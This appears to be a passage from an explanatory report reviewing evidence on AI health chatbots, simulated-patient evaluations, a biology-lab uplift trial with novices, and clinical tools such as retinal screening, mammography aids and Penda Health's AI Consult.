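| Participant with the model: named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone: chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant with the model: chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

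People with a chatbot did no better or worse than the control group at choosing a course of action. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. People with a chatbot did significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If 33% of chatbot users named a relevant condition, that odds ratio would mean about 46% of the control group did.

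The fall from about 95% to under 35% probably overstates how much worse the models did when people used them. An answer counted as correct if any one of the conditions it listed matched, so a long list had a better chance than a short one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone could easily name more. The gap was much smaller for the course of action, where each answer was a single choice out of five. The models averaged 56.3% on their own, and their users scored under 44.2%.

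### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions. GPT-4o mentioned at least one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The models did much worse in conversation than when they had the full scenario, but they still mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as users named one in their final answers. Even if no participant thought of a relevant condition themselves, only about half of those who were shown one can have included it in their answer.

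Participants had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants named in their final answers. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have been almost as accurate. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who co-authored the study adds that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when the chatbot mentioned it.

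To find out why the models did worse in conversation, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

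The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, it gave too much weight to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the best-known example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, which told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues note that only the person who got the right advice said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important sign of a bleed. News reports such as Newsmax's *Study* (2026) instead attributed the different advice to wording, since one person wrote "worst headache ever" and the other called the headache "terrible". Even without mention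 of a sudden onset, the advice to lie down was poor, because both people reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. With a severe headache, these can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario.

Some participants made the chatbot's task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One held back information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) found similar problems among 15 people using ordinary chatbots for health information. One did not want to "spill everything out" before finding out how good the chatbot was. Another did not know whether to start with a few symptoms or a whole medical history. Eleven found it hard to describe bodily sensations in a way the chatbot would understand.

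Users could also correct a model. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, one participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how often each kind of failure occurs, and readers may disagree about what went wrong. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two people rated how well the models communicated in 12 of the study's conversations. When a model failed to reply, one rater interpreted it as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

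Doctors ask for the information they are missing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final diagnosis. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that language models are poorly prepared for this work because their training teaches them to continue the text they are given rather than notice what is missing from it. The trial did not test this argument, but it would explain why GPT-4o offered advice about the headache without first asking how it began.

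### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

Developers often test medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find hard.

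An exam question leaves out both steps at which the participants lost information. The question's writer has already chosen the facts that matter and put them in medical terms, and nobody has to understand the answer or act on it. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap in scores, because some conditions had very few questions. With only six questions about tinnitus and ten about the brain bleed, one lucky answer could change the score for either condition by 10 points or more.

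Tests with simulated patients seem closer to real use because the model has to hold a conversation. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave it a scenario and told it to use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. GPT-4o then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran this ten times for each combination of model and scenario.

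| | Model alone | Simulated patient with the model | Real participant with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced part of the drop in accuracy at naming conditions, but none of the drop at choosing what to do. It also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 30 points higher at choosing what to do in one scenario than in another, real people scored only about 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated.

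The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. They were all the same model following the same instructions, so ten runs were more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. A developer could tell the simulator to forget or withhold symptoms, but would need data from real people to know which symptoms and how often.

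Researchers still rely on simulated patients because they are cheap and put nobody at risk. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that a chatbot followed medical flowcharts with 99.1% accuracy in 37,200 tests with simulated conversations. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 plays the patients, scores the conversations and runs the tool that decides how urgently patients need care, although people also rated some of the output. Tests like these can catch a chatbot that takes the wrong branch of a flowchart, but they are poor evidence of how many members of the public would go to the right place for care.

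### Would newer models do better?

In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, objected that current models are significantly better at health questions than the one in the trial, which the company has since retired. The spokesperson cited internal data showing fewer invented facts and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations.

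This objection is stronger for the course of action than for the conditions. The old models chose the right course only 56.3% of the time, so a better model would give users better advice. But they already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could add little. To help users identify conditions more often, a newer model would have to get more information from them or make its best suggestion harder to miss.

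Tests of newer models suggest that incomplete information is still a problem. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study that gave 21 models, including GPT-5, the facts of 29 cases in stages. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible causes, which a patient with a few symptoms needs.

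In a test of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, the chatbot recommended too little care for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of problems that people could have treated at home, according to *CARE-Bench*. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* adds that in borderline cases its recommendation often changed, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. A worried person might easily repeat such a remark to a chatbot.

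Researchers disagree about how far these percentages apply to ordinary conversations. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated parts of the test and argues that its format, including its multiple-choice answers, affected the chatbot's behavior. It also rejects the simple claim that natural conversation would solve the problem. These tests used written cases rather than patients, so they can't show whether newer models help people more than the old ones did.

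A direct answer would need another randomised trial with members of the public. According to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, ran from April to July 2025 with 6,360 participants, about five times as many as the UK trial. It compares people using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with people using a search engine. Like the UK trial, it uses written cases, so it can test whether the UK result depended on the models but not whether it depended on people acting out an illness.

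The user's knowledge may matter as much as the model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. Medical students know which findings to mention and can recognise a plausible answer. But the trial had no untrained participants for comparison. It also used rare diseases that the students could seldom identify alone, so the model could help more than it would with a cold or gallstones.

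### Acted symptoms and real ones

Another objection is that the participants were describing illnesses they did not have. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told CNA that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients can describe their symptoms without looking them up in a scenario, and they have more at stake than participants who were paid £2.25. But they may also be frightened or in pain, and they have no written summary to consult. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and acknowledge that their participants did not feel the urgency of a real emergency.

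The trial was also a controlled experiment, so its conditions differed from ordinary use. At home, people can ask a chatbot and then check the NHS website or phone a relative. In the trial, the groups with a chatbot relied on search engines much less than the control group did. The trial therefore came closer to comparing chatbots with web searches than to testing what happens when people add a chatbot to their other sources. Someone who uses both might do better than either group.

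In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google adapted the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask about people's symptoms and circumstances before answering their health questions. After interviews with 33 people, they asked 130 others to discuss a health question of their own with both the adapted and the unmodified chatbot, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the adapted chatbot and rated it as more helpful, better suited to their situation and a more efficient way to get useful information, even though it sometimes took several messages to give a full answer.

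This is good evidence that people will put up with questions, but it doesn't show whether the questions led to better decisions, because the researchers measured satisfaction and did not know what was wrong with the participants. People can prefer the version of a tool that leaves more of its errors uncorrected, as the fat-content experiment in the previous section showed. The two chatbots also had different screen layouts, which may explain some of the preference.

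Older symptom checkers, which take users through a structured list of questions, also avoid relying on patients to know what to mention. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested one on cases based on real patients who had originally been sent to the wrong level of care. The checker was right 91% of the time, but this score is for the tool on its own. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study in which people became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services after using a symptom assessment platform. This is more encouraging than the UK trial, because the study looked at the care people actually sought as well as their intentions. But a change after using the platform does not show whether they would have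 done just as well with a web search.

Developers already hold far larger records of real use. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free website where people could choose between a fixed questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. The records show what users reported and what they said they would do next. But the two groups of users may have differed from the start, so a difference in their plans would not show which version gave better help.

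### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models help beginners learn skills that could be misused to make a dangerous virus. Models outperform experts on some written tests of this knowledge. The beginners had eight weeks in a laboratory and could see when their experiments failed, whereas participants in the medical study had one conversation and no way to find out whether the advice was right.

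Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use AI tools, which were the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone, without instructions for the experiments, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

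| | Internet and language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure means very little, because only nine people finished. If two more people in the first group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without them. At the low rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a real doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time, so it can't show that the models were useless.

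The cell-growing task is more informative because most people completed it. The group with language models did better, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). That comparison leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, so the groups may be less alike than they were when randomised.

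Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range. For example, if 20 in 100 beginners would complete a task using the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 would complete it using language models as well, but the true number could be as low as 15 or as high as 52.

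Although the interval is wide, it makes a threefold improvement on a typical task unlikely, which matters to anyone who expected the models to turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It does not rule out a small harm, or a twofold improvement, which could be important for a dangerous skill. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models help at all, so a fair reading is that they probably help modestly. It would be wrong to conclude that they have no effect or that a 40% improvement has been proven. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, although other versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates.

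The results for partial progress fit this pattern. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with language models reached each of 21 steps. The models seem to have helped people get started and follow a procedure. They were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right materials.

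As in the medical trial, users may have had trouble asking for what they needed and recognising wrong answers. Forty per cent of those with language models never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to complete the cell-growing task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like.

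Unlike most of the chatbot users in the medical trial, these participants had the models in addition to their usual sources, which may be one reason they did not do worse overall. They also had an easier job than someone starting from nothing, because the laboratory was fully equipped, the researchers had simplified some of the work, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project.

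## What happened when diagnostic tools entered clinics?

Google tried out a program in Thailand that detects eye disease from photographs. The program didn't depend on patients describing their symptoms well, but taking photographs it could read was one of the main difficulties.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, caused by diabetes. It can cause blindness if doctors don't find it early. In *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retina specialists. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but clinics were struggling to do so.

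*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the program arrived. A nurse photographed each patient's retina and looked for signs of disease. Most nurses felt they could spot disease but not judge how severe it was. They emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for the results. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually got an answer within days.

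Google's program could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic. Nurses hoped to learn from its readings. One said of doctors, "They don't believe us," and some nurses hoped the program would also help them convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

Beede, a researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited 11 clinics over eight months to interview nurses and watch them use the program. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs it received. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a certain standard, because a blur or a dark area can hide signs of disease. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting.

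At first, patients whose photographs the program rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected photograph, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections also delayed the program, which had to upload every photograph. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

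A made-up example shows how much rejected photographs can matter. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have serious eye disease. The program rejects the photographs of 21% of patients, both among those with the disease and among those without it. For the remaining patients, its sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 95%.

| | Serious disease | No serious disease |
|---|---|---|
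| Program flags disease | 72 | 36 |
| Program finds no disease | 7 | 675 |
| Program rejects the photograph | 21 | 189 |

If the clinic refers everyone with a rejected photograph, 189 people without serious disease will have to travel, about five times as many as those who travel because of a false alarm. The 21 people with serious disease in the bottom row will get a diagnosis only if they make the trip. A test that scored the program only on readable photographs would not reveal either problem.

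In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing rejected photographs alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip without changing the model, but it took up the time of eye specialists, of whom Thailand had too few.

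The program also helped nurses identify disease on the spot and refer patients sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients didn't much mind whether a person or a program read their photographs. Interviews and observation are good for finding such problems and benefits, but they can't show whether the program saved anyone's sight.

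### Did the problems last?

The program did well on accuracy in Thailand's national screening programme. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) analysed results from 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The program gave its results during the visit, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The researchers compared the program's results and the regional specialists' judgments with those of a separate panel of specialists.

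| Detecting disease that threatens sight | Program | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The program's higher sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). The results are strong evidence that the program could read photographs of real patients as well as specialists could.

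The accuracy study is weaker evidence that the problems Beede's team saw had gone away. Its screening ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Beede's team did their fieldwork alongside a study of the program's performance and published their paper in April 2020, so the two studies probably describe much of the same period. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) note that the accuracy study also reported slow internet and trouble with cameras and their operators. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand were rejected. In the accuracy study, 31.5% of patients were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or an unreadable image.

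Yuan and Lee call several of the program's expected benefits "implied but unproven", including better referral attendance among patients who get an immediate result. They also point out that the Thai programme's usual graders are not retina specialists, so the program might do less well with them than it did in the study. Finding more disease helps patients only if someone is available to treat them.

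Image quality was still a problem in a later Indian study of ARDA, Google's retinal screening algorithm. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), ARDA could not grade 20.9% of 4,537 patients' images for retinopathy, while human graders could not grade 13.1%. ARDA therefore rejected at least 351 images that people could grade. Many of the other rejected images were probably bad photographs, and loosening the program's standard for image quality would not have made them safe to grade.

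Who takes the photograph also seems to matter. The Hospitalist describes a US study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by trained photographers in specialty clinics. The patients also differed, so training may not explain the whole gap.

One remedy is to tell the photographer at once that a picture is poor. In *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* (2021), a program called DeepDR checked 5,176 images of 1,294 older people as staff took them. It rated 28.7% as low quality, and staff retook each of those once. The second attempt was good enough in 71.6% of cases, leaving about 8% of the images unusable. Sensitivity for an early stage of the disease rose from 78.5% to 87.6% after the better photographs replaced the poor ones.

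Google Research says that it and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia have provided over one million screenings. If so, clinics kept using the program despite the early difficulties, although this count does not show how many patients received treatment.

### The first mammography aids

The Thai clinics tested their program with specialists checking its work. In the United States, software for reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) came into wide use before anyone knew its effect in ordinary practice.

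The older software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. A radiologist is supposed to read the mammogram first, then look at the marks and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, increased its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

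Early results were encouraging. In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), Freer and Ulissey had radiologists read 12,860 mammograms, first on their own and then with the software's marks. The radiologists found 41 cancers on the first look and 8 more after seeing the marks, an increase of 19.5%. But the study counted all 8 as a gain from the software. If the radiologists read less carefully the first time because they knew the software would check, they might have found some of those 8 without it by reading as carefully as usual.

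Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied the records of 429,345 mammograms taken in ordinary practice at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time.

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
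| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 4.1% | 3.2% |

Computer-aided detection (CAD) led to about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and the biopsy rate rose by almost 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but the increase could easily be due to chance, and the number of cancers found hardly changed.

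CAD's early results may partly reflect radiologists' inexperience with it and software that still needed improvement. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied a later period in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 to about 130,000 read without it. Specificity was almost identical (91.6% with CAD, 91.4% without), so the extra false alarms had gone. But sensitivity was no better (85.3% with CAD, 87.3% without), and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

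Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. Their odds of catching a cancer were 47% lower when they used it. For a radiologist who catches 87% of cancers unaided, that would mean catching about 78% with CAD. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3% to 71% lower, and the radiologists may have seen different patients with CAD than without it. Still, the result raises the concern that some radiologists trusted a mammogram too much when CAD had marked nothing on it.

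False marks may explain why CAD helped so little. If the software puts two false marks on each mammogram, 1,000 mammograms would have 2,000 false marks and only about five cancers. A radiologist who has to dismiss hundreds of false marks for every correct one may well dismiss the correct one too.

### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could help decide which mammograms needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI.

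The AI program, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious spots on the higher-scoring mammograms. Radiologists decided whom to recall in both groups.

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*. Gommers and colleagues (2026) later reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

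| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms, as a share of women screened | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In a randomised trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. This is much better evidence than either side had in the argument over computer-aided detection (CAD).

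Interval cancers, which screening failed to catch in time, are a stricter test than the number of cancers found, because screening can find more cancers by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the researchers' goal of showing that the rate would be no more than 20% higher. The trial therefore shows that cutting the second reading for most women did not lead to many more missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces them.

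The higher sensitivity should also be interpreted carefully. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until a later screening, or for good. Some women may benefit from earlier treatment, but sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm, and women gain nothing from having those treated. Results from later screenings should help to distinguish the two kinds of cancer, because standard screening would eventually find the dangerous ones that AI found early.

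### Why the newer aid did better

One difference is that the models improved. According to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, a newsletter article on two studies of Google's breast cancer model, programs that learned from large collections of mammograms began to outperform older methods in the mid-2010s. In one of the studies, the model was more sensitive than the first human reader, and its specificity was lower but statistically equivalent. Radiologists have less reason to ignore a model that makes fewer false marks.

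The tool's role also changed. CAD gave radiologists extra marks to check on each mammogram, usually in the US, where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. In MASAI, the score determined which mammograms a second radiologist would read. Cancer is much more common among the mammograms with the highest scores, so a second reading of those is more likely to find it. The saving in work won't carry over to US clinics, because they have no routine second reading to remove.

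The third difference is when the testing took place. Lång and colleagues (2023) published a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women in MASAI while follow-up for interval cancers was still under way. If radiologists had found far fewer cancers in the AI group, clinics would have had an early reason not to adopt the program. By the time Lehman and colleagues published their results, US clinics had been using CAD for more than a decade and insurers were paying for it.

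Early testing doesn't make a tool work better, but it can keep a useless one out of clinics. The improvement must have come from the model, the workflow or both, but MASAI tested them together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, researchers would have to run the new model in the old role, marking spots for a single radiologist, and compare the results. MASAI also used one program in one part of Sweden, so other programs and other countries need separate trials.

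### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

A study that compares doctors with and without AI usually assumes that the doctors without it work as they always did. That may no longer be true if they use AI on other days.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight possible growths on the video. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with those from the three months after.

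| | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was six percentage points lower than before they began using it (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain it. Doctors who get used to a program highlighting growths may search the screen less actively when the program is off.

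But nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could also be responsible. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. Doctors may have been busier and spent less time looking for adenomas, whether or not they had lost any skill. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, for reasons the adjustment didn't account for.

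The bottom row of the table gives another reason for doubt, because even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Loss of skill could explain this only if it outweighed all the help the AI gave. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower both of the later figures.

The study is a good reason to investigate loss of skill, but it doesn't prove that AI caused any. A stronger study would introduce the tool at randomly chosen centres and track doctors' unassisted work both there and at centres without it. If the loss is real, it matters whenever the tool is switched off or fails. It would also make AI appear more helpful than it is in trials where the comparison group consists of doctors whose skills it has weakened.

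### Tools that doctors stop opening

A tool can't affect a decision if the doctor never looks at it. In the pneumonia example at the start of the report, a program that was right 90% of the time raised the doctor's accuracy by about six percentage points. If the doctor opened it for only 30% of patients, and those patients were typical, the average gain across all patients would be about two points.

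In a four-week study at a hospital emergency department, doctors' use of SHAKED, an advice tool built on several language models, fell from 68% to 30% of cases. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in Nature Medicine. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. Patients stayed for 4.9 hours on average in both units.

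Doctors were also less likely to open the tool later in a shift, with the odds falling 28% each hour. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 70% of patients at the start would open it for about 39% after four hours and 14% after eight.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible but not the only explanation. Late in a shift, doctors may mostly be seeing patients for whom they have already made the main decisions. Fatigue within a shift also can't easily explain the fall in use over four weeks, since each week presumably included both early and late hours. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the tool was worth opening. They were much more likely to use it for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98). The low figure is less of a failure than it looks if doctors skipped the tool mainly when they didn't need it.

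The number of clicks an AI system required seems to have put off staff at an eye clinic in Beijing. TechNode's *Tsinghua University launches AI-driven hospital to train next-gen doctors* (2025) reported that the university would pilot AI in several departments of Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, including ophthalmology. The eye clinic began using the system, AI-TEC, that November. It has separate programs to take a patient's history, set priorities, support diagnosis and treatment decisions, and help with follow-up. Ophthalmologists remain in charge.

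*Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients* (Parker, 2026) describes the first results, which the clinic's team also published in Nature Medicine. The team first had to deal with poor images. Adding 1,426 sharp, correctly labelled images improved the system more than the earlier set of nearly 27,000 lower-quality ones, and its AUROC for identifying eye diseases rose above 0.93. Yet five months after the launch, staff used the AI in only 41 of that month's 1,113 examinations (3.7%).

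The team then reduced the clicks and typing the system required. Use increased greatly the following month, to 259 of 1,126 examinations (23%), although the change had nothing to do with accuracy. The simpler design may not explain the whole increase, because staff may also have responded to the attention or to reminders that the system existed. A month is also too short to tell whether the increase lasted. In the emergency department, use had fallen by more than half within four weeks.

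Distrust, disrupted work and alert fatigue are also among the reasons that promising tools go unused, according to *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of emergency and intensive care staff at Emory Healthcare. Alert fatigue means that people stop responding to warnings because they get so many, as they might with the Epic Sepsis Model's frequent false alarms. Requiring fewer clicks would not solve that problem, and making such a tool harder to ignore could make it worse.

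## Does advice from a language model improve patient care?

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, also found that staff often skip a tool that takes extra clicks. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, which let clinicians ask a language model for comments on a patient's record by pressing a button and choosing a topic. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. In January 2025 Penda replaced it with a version that checks every visit automatically.

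Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship. When the officer finishes one part of the record, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can choose whether to read. A red alert means a serious concern. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to follow the advice.

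WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example of how advice from an AI tool can help. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have sent the child home on any other day.

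### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large study of the new version, which compared 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

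The table shows the results after a one-month settling-in period. The error rates are estimates calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
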